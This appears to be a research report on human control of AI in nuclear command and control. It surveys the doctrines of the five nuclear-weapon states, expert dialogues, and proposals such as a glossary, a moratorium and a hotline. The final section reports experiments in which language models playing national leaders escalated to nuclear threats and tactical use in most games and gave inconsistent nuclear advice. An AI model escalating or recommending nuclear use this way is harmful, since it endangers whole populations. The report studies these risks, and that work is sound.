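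China has been somewhat more flexible in practice than in its doctrine. It held arms control consultations with the United States in November 2023, though they reportedly achieved little before China suspended them. It has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, but accounts differ on whether it also notifies other countries. The European Council on Foreign Relations states that China voluntarily notified the United States and other countries before its Pacific missile tests of 2024 and 2026, while the South China Morning Post reported criticism of China for omitting the customary notice in July 2026. Both accounts could be true if China gave some notice but less than other governments expected.

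### Russia

In a short passage of its 2026 report, Russia says that under its doctrine the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It says it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by the highest military and political leadership. Russia calls this approach "an absolute constant" and says technological progress has not changed it.

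strategicsimplicity, which quotes the passage, knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind and welcomed it as a possible basis for agreement. In its general statement to the conference, the Russian Federation referred the other delegations to the report, so the passage was not a stray line in a document that its authors had forgotten.

Russia's wording differs from both of the smaller agreements. "The field of nuclear weapons" is broader than the decision to use them, which is all the Lima sentence covers. But "involvement" is weaker than control, a word Russia applies only to the leadership. The passage describes what Russia does without promising to continue, although "constant" comes close to a promise. Like the other two texts, it does not mention AI by name.

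A month later, by Tariq Rauf's account, Russia alone opposed the passage on AI in the conference's draft outcome document. A speech to the UN Disarmament Commission in April suggests how these two seemingly contradictory acts fit together. Speaking for the Russian delegation, Vorontsov (2026) called human control an important means of ensuring that states comply with international law, and said each state should choose its specific forms and methods. On this view, Russia can describe its own practice in a national report but should not have to accept a common standard that other countries could use to judge it.

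Vorontsov was discussing military AI in general. He said that weapons with AI could outperform human operators and avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical condition, or by moral and religious attitudes, and he saw no convincing grounds for new limits on such weapons. His point about operators would be alarming if he had meant it to apply to nuclear command, because a person's hesitation is one of the main things that human control of nuclear weapons is supposed to preserve. Nothing in the speech suggests that Russia wants to remove that hesitation from nuclear command, and its NPT report suggests that it does not.

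He also called the international summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, "destructive", because a limited group of countries draws up standards there and then offers them to everyone else. He preferred the UN Disarmament Commission and the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. He praised the Commission's consensus rule for protecting every state's interests, which confirms that Russia values forums where it can block a result. Russia had voted against the resolution that set up the Geneva exchange, but it still planned to attend, while the United States skipped it. Russia wanted the participants to discuss how the UN should handle the subject rather than its substance.

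#### Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, is the hardest case to reconcile with Russia's claim that humans are involved. The Washington Times describes the system as automatic, but the journalist David Hoffman gives a different account in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with a former Soviet officer who worked on it.

In Hoffman's account, the leaders activate Perimeter during a crisis. It then checks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and tests whether its links to the leadership still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can launch special rockets that fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the missiles below. Soviet designers had considered a version without a crew, but the leadership did not adopt it.

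Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. It is not publicly known whether the crew still has the same role or whether Russia has added any AI.

If Hoffman is right, Russia can fairly claim human involvement, since people switch Perimeter on and other people fire the rockets. The claim of strict control by the highest leadership is harder to defend, because the system is meant for use when those leaders are dead. Russia could answer that the leaders exercised control in advance by activating it. A joint text requiring human control over every critical step might raise awkward questions about a system that Russia regards as essential to deterrence. This would be a plausible reason for Moscow to prefer vague wording, but no Russian official is known to have given it.

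#### Conditions for talks

Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov set out Russia's conditions for wider nuclear talks in Moscow on 16 April 2026. In *Is There a Future for Arms Control*, Ryabkov (2026) accused Washington of avoiding the inclusion of Britain and France in any multilateral negotiations, which was imperative for Russia. He also wanted talks to cover everything that affects strategic stability. His examples included American missile defence, ground-launched missiles deployed abroad and weapons in space, but not AI. The parties would first have to stop encroaching on one another's core interests and address the causes of their conflicts, which in practice means at least NATO's expansion.

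On these terms, a separate agreement on AI would be difficult even if Russia agreed with all of its content. Russia also said in its NPT report that measures to reduce nuclear risk cannot be separated from the wider security situation and cannot produce results at present. strategicsimplicity interprets this as a refusal to pursue such measures through the group of five. Shah is a little more hopeful, reporting that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted agreeing to additional measures but had recently been willing to discuss specific ones. Both accounts can be true, because a government can discuss a measure without accepting it.

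Russia was also under less pressure to compromise than before. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, wrote for the European Leadership Network that Russia came to the 2026 conference in a visibly stronger position than a year earlier, mostly because of what the United States and Israel had done. Ryabkov played down the importance of an outcome document and said that any text would have to rest on the lowest common denominator. Russia reportedly did not think a sentence on human control met that description, although it might seem to.

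### The 2026 dispute over strategic stability talks

The three Western states and China clashed at the conference over whether all five should hold talks on strategic stability. On 29 April, Sun Xiaobo responded to the American proposal that Yeaw had just presented by saying China had "no interest". The three Western states made their joint appeal three weeks later.

Sun accused "one certain country" of exaggerating the nuclear threat from others as a pretext for spending trillions of dollars on its own weapons. Flatoff and Kimball had no doubt that he meant the United States. He saw the proposed dialogue as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to pass its responsibilities on to others. He did not object to all discussion of nuclear risk, and in November Xi agreed to a dialogue on the subject with Trump and Putin at Shenzhen.

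Russia and China also blamed the United States for the end of New START and urged it to accept Moscow's offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year while the two sides explored a successor. Ryabkov had made the same complaint two weeks earlier, accusing Washington of choosing complete freedom of action. strategicsimplicity calls the Russian offer empty, because Russia had refused to carry out the treaty's inspections or to discuss a replacement. Both criticisms have some merit, since the offer would have kept a limit in place but neither side could have checked it as the treaty intended.

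In their appeal of 21 May, the three Western states asked for talks that would "promote mutual transparency and adopt concrete risk reduction measures". They also supported better monitoring of nuclear tests. The British and French signatures are more notable than the American one because both countries have been reluctant about wider talks. Signing does not necessarily reverse that position, since they could join talks on transparency and risk without accepting any limit on their arsenals.

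The appeal nominally met Russia's demand that Britain and France take part. But Russia presumably wants them there so that their weapons count towards a Western total, and the appeal does not mention totals.

The governments' conditions therefore conflict. The United States insists on including China, and Russia insists on including Britain and France. Satisfying both would require a meeting of all five, the format China rejected in April. China wants the United States and Russia to make cuts first, while Russia wants a broad settlement of security disputes before it discusses cuts. AI did not cause this deadlock, but Russia ties measures to reduce nuclear risk to the wider security situation. If it treated a text on AI as one of those measures, the text would have to wait until the other disputes were settled.

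The final draft of the failed outcome document offered a modest way around this. It called for structured, in-person discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' national reports at the next review conference, in 2031. Other countries could then have asked Russia what it meant by decisive human involvement, or Britain how much AI it allows in its strategic systems. Nothing now requires the five to answer such questions there.

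### AI in the P5 process since 2022

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes official accounts of P5 meetings, and none of the accounts of meetings since 2022 mentions AI. The communiqué of the Paris conference in December 2021 lists the subjects the five were then working on: doctrines, risk reduction, a glossary, nuclear-weapon-free zones, a ban on producing fissile material, and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The later accounts are much shorter and cover only doctrines and risk.

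| Coordinator | Period | Meetings on record | Subjects made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | September 2020 to 2022 | Paris, December 2021 | The six subjects above, among others |
| United States | 2022 to 2023 | Cairo, June 2023 | Risk reduction and doctrines |
| Russia | 2023 to 2024 | Riyadh, February 2024; Geneva, July 2024 | None |
| China | 2024 to 2025 | Dubai, December 2024 | Doctrines |
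| United Kingdom | September 2025 to September 2026 | Two by early 2026, the latest in December 2025 | Doctrines, perceptions of risk, practical steps |
| France | Since September 2026 | None yet published | None |

Independent observers, including the Future of Life Institute, agree with the official record. In January 2026, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy*, a summary of an unofficial meeting, noted that no NPT meeting had discussed the link between AI and nuclear weapons in substance, and suggested using the P5 process to do so. Shah wrote in April of an absence of "structured" work, which does not rule out that a delegate raised AI during a session on risk. The British reference to "practical steps" could also cover almost anything. But nobody has reported that AI was ever a regular agenda item.

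In January 2022 the leaders of the five states jointly said that each intended to maintain and strengthen "national measures to prevent unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons". A launch that a machine ordered by mistake would be such a use. This commitment, which both Russia and China accepted, is the nearest thing to a P5 position on AI in nuclear command. The leaders did not specify how much a government may automate as long as it believes that its safeguards work.

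Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. Shah calls the result a major rupture. The Western members adopted a rule of no "business as usual" with Russia, which some applied more strictly than others. Britain was cautious about sending more senior people or expanding the agenda. That caution helps explain why nobody added AI to it, as the subject became prominent just as the governments were trying to minimize their contacts.

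At the 2019 Beijing conference, most delegation heads were senior officials, up to the rank of deputy minister, and the five states agreed on a joint programme. Since 2022 the recorded meetings have been only at expert or working level, and whichever country was in the chair has issued its own announcement. Russia's notices for the Riyadh and Geneva meetings give the date, place and participants but do not describe the discussions.

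Governments and observers disagree about how useful the remaining meetings are. China described the Dubai discussion of doctrines as candid and timely, and Britain reported "substantive exchanges" under its own chairmanship. But the UK government also wrote in its 2025 draft report that Russia's invasion and nuclear rhetoric had limited progress, and it urged Russia to take part "meaningfully and honestly". Shah found the talks on doctrine useful but largely static, because delegations gave formal presentations that did little to test how others understood them. Shah's account is more persuasive, since each chair has an interest in presenting its own meetings as a success.

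The P5's glossary of nuclear terms could be useful for AI. In 2011 the five set up a working group on the glossary, which China has led. They announced a first edition for the 2015 NPT conference and endorsed a second in December 2021. The Future of Life Institute suggests adding terms for AI. This would answer Russia's complaint that states have no common definitions, in a forum limited to nuclear powers and led by a country that Russia trusts. It would also be slow, since the first edition took about four years, when the five were on far better terms.

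### Objections to the principle and to everything else

None of the five governments has publicly argued that a machine should be allowed to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their stated objections are to the wording of particular texts, the forum, or the other countries taking part.

| State | Principle of human control | Wording | Forum | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accepts | Too little about AI's benefits | Rejects global governance of AI | Insists on China in nuclear talks |
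| United Kingdom and France | Accept | Too little about AI's benefits | Reluctant to discuss their forces outside the P5 process | Limit their dealings with Russia |
| China | Accepts for the decision to use the weapons | Has accepted only the narrow version | Rejects the multilateral talks that Washington proposes | Wants the largest arsenals to act first |
| Russia | States that it practises human involvement | Wants agreed definitions, with the form left to each state | Opposes REAIM; prefers bodies that work by consensus | Wants Britain and France in wider talks |

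In 2024, China accepted the Lima sentence two months after declining the broader Seoul text, once its objection to the forum no longer applied. Its earlier refusal was therefore not a rejection of human control as such, though an objection to a forum can be a polite way of rejecting the principle.

Nobody has tested Russia in the same way, because nobody has publicly offered it a text with definitions, written among nuclear powers in a body that works by consensus. If Russia refused even that, it would be reasonable to suspect that it objects to being bound at all. Its 2026 report makes that somewhat less likely, because a government that wanted to keep the option of automated launch had no need to write the passage.

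The United States wants multilateral talks on nuclear weapons but opposes multilateral rules on AI, while China wants international restrictions on AI but opposes the nuclear talks. CNews reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, implied at the Security Council in September that the American position would help certain powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". AI in nuclear command involves both subjects, so each government can find a reason to avoid it. Neither objection applied to the Lima sentence, because it set up no nuclear talks and no system of AI rules.

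### Public doctrine as evidence

Governments publish doctrine partly to influence their rivals, and some admit it. Britain, for example, says that being vague about when it would use its nuclear weapons makes its deterrent more effective. A doctrine paper is therefore unlikely to describe fully how a government would behave in a crisis.

Doctrine is more reliable when it describes the freedom a government wants to keep. Britain's reservation about emerging technologies makes its promise to non-nuclear states look weaker, so Britain had little to gain from inventing the reservation. Russia's insistence that each state choose its own form of human control is credible for the same reason, because it invites suspicion that Russia has something to hide.

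General assurances are worth less, especially when outsiders cannot check them. In its 2026 report, Russia also states that it keeps central control of the nuclear weapons it has stationed in Belarus and never transfers that control to anyone. strategicsimplicity notes that remarks by the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, are in some tension with this, and that Russia asserts the point without explaining it. Observers can at least look for storage sites and delivery vehicles in Belarus, but they have no comparable way to see whether an officer in any of the five states checks a computer's assessment.

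Governments also have a motive to sound reassuring. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a state planning to invest heavily in AI for nuclear command might deny the risks to calm its public. Published information can go out of date without anyone withdrawing it. The warhead figures in Russia's 2026 report date from 2022, and by April the United States had released none since 2024.

Shah's proposal for the P5 process would make the documents more useful. Each state would present its understanding of another's doctrine and the forces behind it, and the other state would correct any mistakes. On human control, for example, an American official might explain what "decisive human involvement" seems to mean for Perimeter, and a Russian official might ask which actions count as critical under the 2022 pledge. Neither would have to reveal any software, and a refusal to answer would also be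 informative.

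## Interviews and unofficial talks among experts

In unofficial talks, experts from all five countries have agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have found it much harder to agree on what human control requires before that decision, even though none of them had to defend a government's position. Most of the published evidence comes from workshops, exchanged papers and war games, and little from formal interviews. Organisers rarely attribute views to individuals in their summaries.

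### The European Leadership Network's study of 2023

The European Leadership Network, a think tank, asked experts outside government to survey the Chinese, French, Russian and British debates on AI in nuclear command. Its researcher Alice Saltini covered the American debate from public documents. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023) also draws on two workshops. At the first, the outside experts presented their survey findings. The second brought together analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies, including experts from all five states. They worked through two exercises in which players believed that an adversary was using AI in its nuclear command or had other AI-enhanced tools.

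Saltini does not say how many people took part or how the organisers chose them. The US State Department's arms control bureau supported the research while the US government was asking China to pledge human control.

Saltini found that all five states saw value in AI for early warning, surveillance, decision support and secure communications, and concluded that all five rejected complete automation of nuclear decisions. For China, the latter conclusion rested on an informal consensus among policy experts, academics and some military officers, because no official document had addressed the point. Xi Jinping affirmed the principle at Lima a year later. Russian experts also agreed that humans should be central to nuclear decisions, more than two years before Russia included a similar statement in its 2026 national report. Unofficial opinion was therefore a good guide to both governments' later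 statements on the basic principle.

The five differed more in what they feared. Chinese analysts worried that AI-enabled command systems could endanger a rival's ability to retaliate and so encourage a first strike. The French were less concerned about using AI themselves than about other nuclear states relying on it too heavily, and British officials worried about adversaries using it unethically. American sources stressed accidental launch and escalation. Some Russian experts feared that even a limited role for AI could undermine stability in a crisis, while others wanted it throughout the command structure. A government that mainly fears other countries' use of AI has a reason to want a joint text, but mostly to restrain those countries.

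They also differed over what keeping a human "in the loop" means. The United States was clear that a person must take the final decision. Saltini found China's position ambiguous and Russia's even less transparent. Russian experts discussed using AI to help plan retaliation, and possibly to transmit launch orders semi-automatically. Semi-automatic transmission would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 Western pledge, which covers carrying out a decision. But Saltini's table of possible uses cites only experts for Russia, not official sources, so it is evidence of a debate among Russian analysts rather than a government plan.

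In the exercises, many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for both early warning and data analysis. They tended to trust AI's advice when it matched what they already believed. Younger participants seemed more willing to trust AI in general, but the number of participants isn't given, so this evidence is little more than anecdotal.

Saltini's main proposal was a moratorium on putting high-risk models into the most sensitive parts of nuclear command. To identify these models, she suggested looking first at the model itself, including how reliable it is and how well people can understand its reasoning, and then at its place in the system. A model that monitors equipment would count as low impact, one that suggests courses of action in a crisis as high, and one that retaliates autonomously as very high. She singled out large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because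 they can give wrong answers very confidently and nobody can fully trace how they reach them.

She left the scoring system for others to develop, so governments cannot yet use the proposal to decide which systems to stop. The moratorium would last until the models became "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks were solved, which on a strict reading could make it permanent.

### The Geneva roundtable of December 2024

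Three weeks after the Lima meeting, political leaders, military officials, strategic experts and AI specialists from the five countries met in Geneva. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) reports that they discussed how to make the American and Chinese agreement work and what an international framework might contain. Strategic Foresight Group organised the meeting with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) as part of a series that began in 2022. The organisers had consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors, so the governments knew about the process, although they had not authorised anyone to negotiate.

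GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) is the organisers' summary. It states that participants expressed several conflicting views and that it is not a consensus document. It is therefore good evidence of which ideas came up, but not that the Chinese or Russian participants accepted any of them.

According to the summary, humans should always make decisions on nuclear use, and experts need to further define the human role so that judgment remains meaningful. Strategic Foresight Group goes further and includes people's assessment of the output of decision-support software. That is much closer to the 2022 pledge than to the Lima sentence.

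The summary's most radical point is that armed forces should not use neural networks at all, least of all in nuclear systems, because their behaviour is unpredictable. Neural networks are the basis of most modern AI, including image recognition and language models. Software that follows fixed rules could still support decisions, as long as people could compare it with another source. This position is much stricter than Saltini's moratorium, and none of the five states seems likely to accept it, since all of them are investing in military AI.

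The two organisers also differ on transparency. GCSP calls it critical in its summary and asks the five to discuss how AI fits into their doctrines. Strategic Foresight Group calls it an ideal that is hard to put into practice, because meaningful transparency would need verification that does not look practical soon. Governments could discuss their doctrines without solving the verification problem, because explaining a doctrine is easier than proving what a piece of software does.

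Participants also suggested joint guidelines against systems that might automatically launch a pre-emptive strike because an algorithm predicted an attack. They also proposed giving the subject to the P5 process's new experts' track.

The Future of Life Institute supported the roundtable, and its February 2025 brief on a framework for AI in the nuclear domain has much the same subject and recommendations. The two are probably best treated as one piece of evidence.

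### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running talks involve only two of the five countries. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have convened American and Chinese experts since October 2019. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, was an undersecretary of defense under President Biden. The Chinese side draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts.

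Several participants described their methods at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said the teams published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak more freely. They also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were especially useful because a country that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers has an incentive to cut corners on safety itself.

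Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios that did not reveal which country's system had caused an accident. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The topics included accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons and the link between AI and nuclear use. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. Schneider said the games also exposed disagreements, but she did not describe them.

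The teams had more difficulty with definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each side built its own glossary to help the other understand what it meant. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said they were mapping how technological traditions, security cultures and perceptions of risk shaped each side's understanding of "meaningful human control", as well as looking for a common definition. Jiang said in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* in May 2026 that more research on real military systems was still needed to establish what the phrase means in practice. Officials from five countries will probably find it even harder to agree on a common glossary, since willing experts from two needed separate ones.

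Even people on the same side can mean different things by "red lines." In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the American researcher Melanie Sisson proposed ways to decide which AI dangers to address first, and published replies from Kahl and two Tsinghua scholars. Of the Tsinghua scholars, Sun Chenghao used "red lines" to mean military uses of AI that states should forbid, while Xiao Qian used it to mean sensitive areas in which the two countries cannot cooperate. Nuclear command is a subject for negotiation under Sun's definition, but might be one to avoid under Xiao's. Xiao cited the Lima understanding as a valuable precedent, however, so she evidently did not want to exclude the whole subject.

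Sun also argued that governments must be able to show that humans are in control, because in many systems the person nominally in charge only gives formal approval. None of the five states has offered to show this to a rival.

#### The papers of September 2026

Shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presented an American view by Sisson and a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang. Both worried most about a cyberattack on nuclear command, which could leave a government only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack.

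The Straits Times reports that Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed barring AI from deciding on nuclear use and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wanted a shared definition of meaningful human control and a military hotline for AI incidents.

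Both rules would still let an officer order an AI-enabled attack on the other side's warning network. In his earlier reply to Sisson, Kahl had suggested a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command at all. That pledge is safer, because a deliberate attack that blinds a warning system could cause as much panic as an accidental one. It is also a bigger concession, because each government would give up an option it may want in a war. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals.

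### Unofficial talks before the Lima statement

There is good evidence that experts agreed on the Lima principle before the two presidents did. At the Brookings event, Kahl said that keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue, and that Biden and Xi had then endorsed it. He gave no date for the experts' agreement, but his wording implies that it came first.

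Other unofficial groups were working on the subject. The organisers of the Geneva meetings held a session on AI in nuclear command in December 2023 and an online meeting in June 2024 (GCSP, *P5 Experts Roundtable*, 2024). Saltini had recommended in November 2023 that the United States hold official talks with both China and Russia on human control over nuclear systems.

It is much less certain that any of this work caused the statement. The United States had adopted the principle in 2022 and was seeking a wider agreement by mid-2023, so it did not need persuading. If the dialogue had an effect, it was probably on the Chinese government. No Chinese official is known to have credited it, and Brookings has an obvious interest in presenting it as a success.

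Still, it could plausibly have helped. Xiao said that when governments are not ready to discuss a subject directly, scholars should do the research beforehand. A former Chinese vice foreign minister chaired the Tsinghua centre when the dialogue began, so its findings could reach officials easily. By the time the two governments negotiated the Lima sentence, Chinese experts had spent about five years discussing these problems with Americans. That may have made the proposal look less like an American trap, although the negotiation was still long.

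### Checking experts' views against documents

People in unofficial talks may not know what their own armed forces are doing. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) instead used official papers and technical, media and industry reports for *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). Of the five nuclear-weapon states, her survey covers China and the United States but not Russia, France or Britain.

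Saalman noticed a change in China's language after Lima. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China wrote of human control over "relevant weapon systems", as it had at the UN in 2021, and did not explicitly mention nuclear ones. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. A more innocent explanation is that a paper on arms control in general might use a general term that includes nuclear weapons. Still, China could easily have repeated the Lima sentence, and its failure to do so weakens any assumption that the sentence has become settled doctrine.

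The US position is also ambiguous, because it promises human "control" over nuclear decisions but only "judgement" over force with conventional weapons. Saalman points out that this difference could complicate rules for missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of weapon. Sun raised a similar problem in his reply to Sisson, arguing that it is often technically infeasible to tell nuclear and conventional delivery systems apart. If a text were limited to "nuclear" systems, states could therefore still dispute which systems it covers.

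Saalman lists many systems, but many of the uses are far from the decision to launch. In China they include missile guidance, radars and early-warning platforms, and in the United States they include maintenance, testing and fault-finding in command equipment. She says only that some of the American uses "may have been" introduced. The survey shows a lot of activity around nuclear forces in both countries, but not that either lets software judge whether an attack is under way.

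Because doctrine is so vague, she suggests starting talks with what AI does in particular systems, since public reports on this are easier to compare. This would move the talks beyond general assurances about human control. However, manufacturers and the media have reasons to exaggerate how much AI a weapon contains, and the governments might refuse to correct them.

### Who takes part

Russian experts contributed to the European Leadership Network's study and attended the December 2024 Geneva roundtable, which appears to be the most recent meeting on AI in nuclear command with experts from all five countries. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, included Russia in preliminary case studies of military AI policy for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, but case studies cannot replace talking to Russians directly. No known meeting has discussed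 with Russian experts what their government meant in 2026 by "decisive human involvement". This is a serious gap because Russia is the only one of the five that has not joined any of the others in a statement on the principle.

The groups are also small and unlikely to be typical. People who spend years in talks on reducing nuclear danger probably favour cooperation more than their colleagues in the armed forces do, and the organisers have aims of their own. The Geneva meetings, for example, are part of an initiative to eliminate all weapons of mass destruction in phases. Agreement in such a group is therefore weak evidence that governments would agree. Disagreement is more informative, because if these people cannot agree on a definition of human control, a lack of goodwill is probably not the only obstacle.

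Two years after Saltini's study, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) again found, in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, that states generally agree that human control is important but have no consensus on how to define it or put it into practice.

Participants cannot commit their governments, however senior they once were. The talks also depend on political conditions. Xiao said that talks became harder whenever Washington imposed more sanctions, and that tension between the two countries had limited the results. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust. That could make the dialogue fairly durable, since both countries would still fear an accidental war if relations got worse.

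### Five proposals and the objections to them

The experts' ideas for the five states are a joint sentence, parallel national declarations, a shared glossary, a moratorium and a hotline. The table compares these ideas with the objections governments have put on record.

| Proposal | Objection it meets | Objection it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sentence on human control | American opposition to global rules on AI, since the five would write it themselves | Russia's demand for agreed definitions first |
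| Parallel national declarations | Russia's view that each state should choose its own form of control | The lack of common definitions |
| Shared glossary | Russia's complaint about definitions | Russia's refusal to separate nuclear risk from wider disputes |
| Moratorium on high-risk models | None directly | Western complaints that texts neglect AI's benefits; Russian opposition to new limits |
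| Hotline for AI incidents | American and Chinese reluctance to slow their own technology | Western limits on dealings with Russia |

The joint sentence would be the easiest to agree on, since only Russia would be accepting anything new. Saltini suggested building it on the five leaders' January 2022 statement, which Russia joined. But the sentence would not settle what a human must do before the decision to use nuclear weapons.

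Parallel declarations avoid the need to negotiate a text. Saltini and the Geneva participants both encouraged the five to publish more about AI in their nuclear policies, and Russia's 2026 report shows that even a reluctant government may do so. However, the five governments could use similar words for quite different practices without anyone noticing. Declarations would be more useful if each government said whether its promise covers warning and advice or only the final decision.

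A glossary could make those differences visible. Xiao said the five states' existing glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged the American and Chinese experts to attempt their own. The experts' parallel format may be the better model, because the five could print their definitions of human control side by side without first agreeing on one. That would fall short of the common definition Russia wants.

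The moratorium has the worst prospects. It offers some reassurance to governments that fear falling behind, but only if they trust everyone else to comply. They might not, Kahl explains, because the same software can have civilian and military uses, and even with military equipment, it is extremely hard to tell from outside whether a satellite or a drone contains AI.

Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, has also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds in military AI. He told the South China Morning Post that countries broadly agreed that nuclear command should be kept strictly out of AI's reach. That is hard to reconcile with Saltini's finding that all five want AI for warning and decision support. The five may agree on keeping AI out of the launch decision, a much smaller commitment.

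The hotline has come closest to adoption, though only between two of the five states. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 covers AI incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The timing does not show that Jiang influenced the two governments, although he had proposed his hotline only weeks earlier. They were already planning talks, and the Geneva participants had suggested a crisis channel in 2024.

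A hotline requires no agreement on human control and no limits on anyone's software, but somebody has to answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. She adds that lower-ranking Chinese officers cannot take the initiative until the top leadership decides on a response, which may take days. After a cyberattack on a warning network, the other government might have only minutes to respond.

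## Experiments and technical studies of human control

A pledge of human control makes accidental nuclear war less likely only if people catch the machine's mistakes. In experiments, trained people often miss them, and how often depends heavily on the task. None of the five states could check how well another's officers do this, or even whether a person is involved. That makes a treaty very difficult, but it does little to explain the lack of a joint statement, because the five have made other promises that nobody can check.

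### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment, in which language models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, with no human players. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. They picked their actions from a list of 30 that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

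News reports widely quoted a figure of 95%, which Payne gives for two different results. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level he labels tactical nuclear use. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the first result in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne.

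The label "tactical use" is slightly too strong. Payne gave each action a hidden score and counted every action scoring 450 or more as tactical use, including two that are only threats, such as targeting major cities and demanding surrender. He notes three cases in which a state made such a threat when nobody had used a nuclear weapon, though those games may have reached actual use later.

The figure also counts games rather than moves, so a 40-turn game with a single strike is included. According to an online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above the tactical level in at most 11% of its moves. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the simulation's accident rule raised to the maximum.

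The rules also favoured escalation in other ways. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which could only make the action more extreme. In one scenario, both players read in their instructions that whoever struck first would probably survive. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming", but a player who made a concession would usually have lost territory.

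Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. He also warns that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding.

Payne cites two earlier experiments, both from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple simulated conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

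*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) was a much larger test with less dramatic results. It varied the country and wording in 151 scenarios and put every question to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

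These results are closer to Payne's than they appear. The players in each of his games made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would have been used at least once in 47% of the games. The rules, the deadlines and the back-and-forth between players could plausibly account for much of the remaining gap.

Such software's inconsistency is at least as worrying in a nuclear briefing as its aggression. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A president who saw only one answer would not know that the same program might give quite different advice if asked again.

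The advice also varied with the country receiving it. Nuclear threats and strikes made up 31% of the answers when North Korea asked, but 10% when the United States did. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and there were no human answers to compare with the models'.

Neither experiment is good evidence about the five states' existing command systems. None of the five has announced that a language model advises its leader on nuclear use, and software that classifies radar tracks is a different kind of program from a language model. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", though he added that models already help to advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

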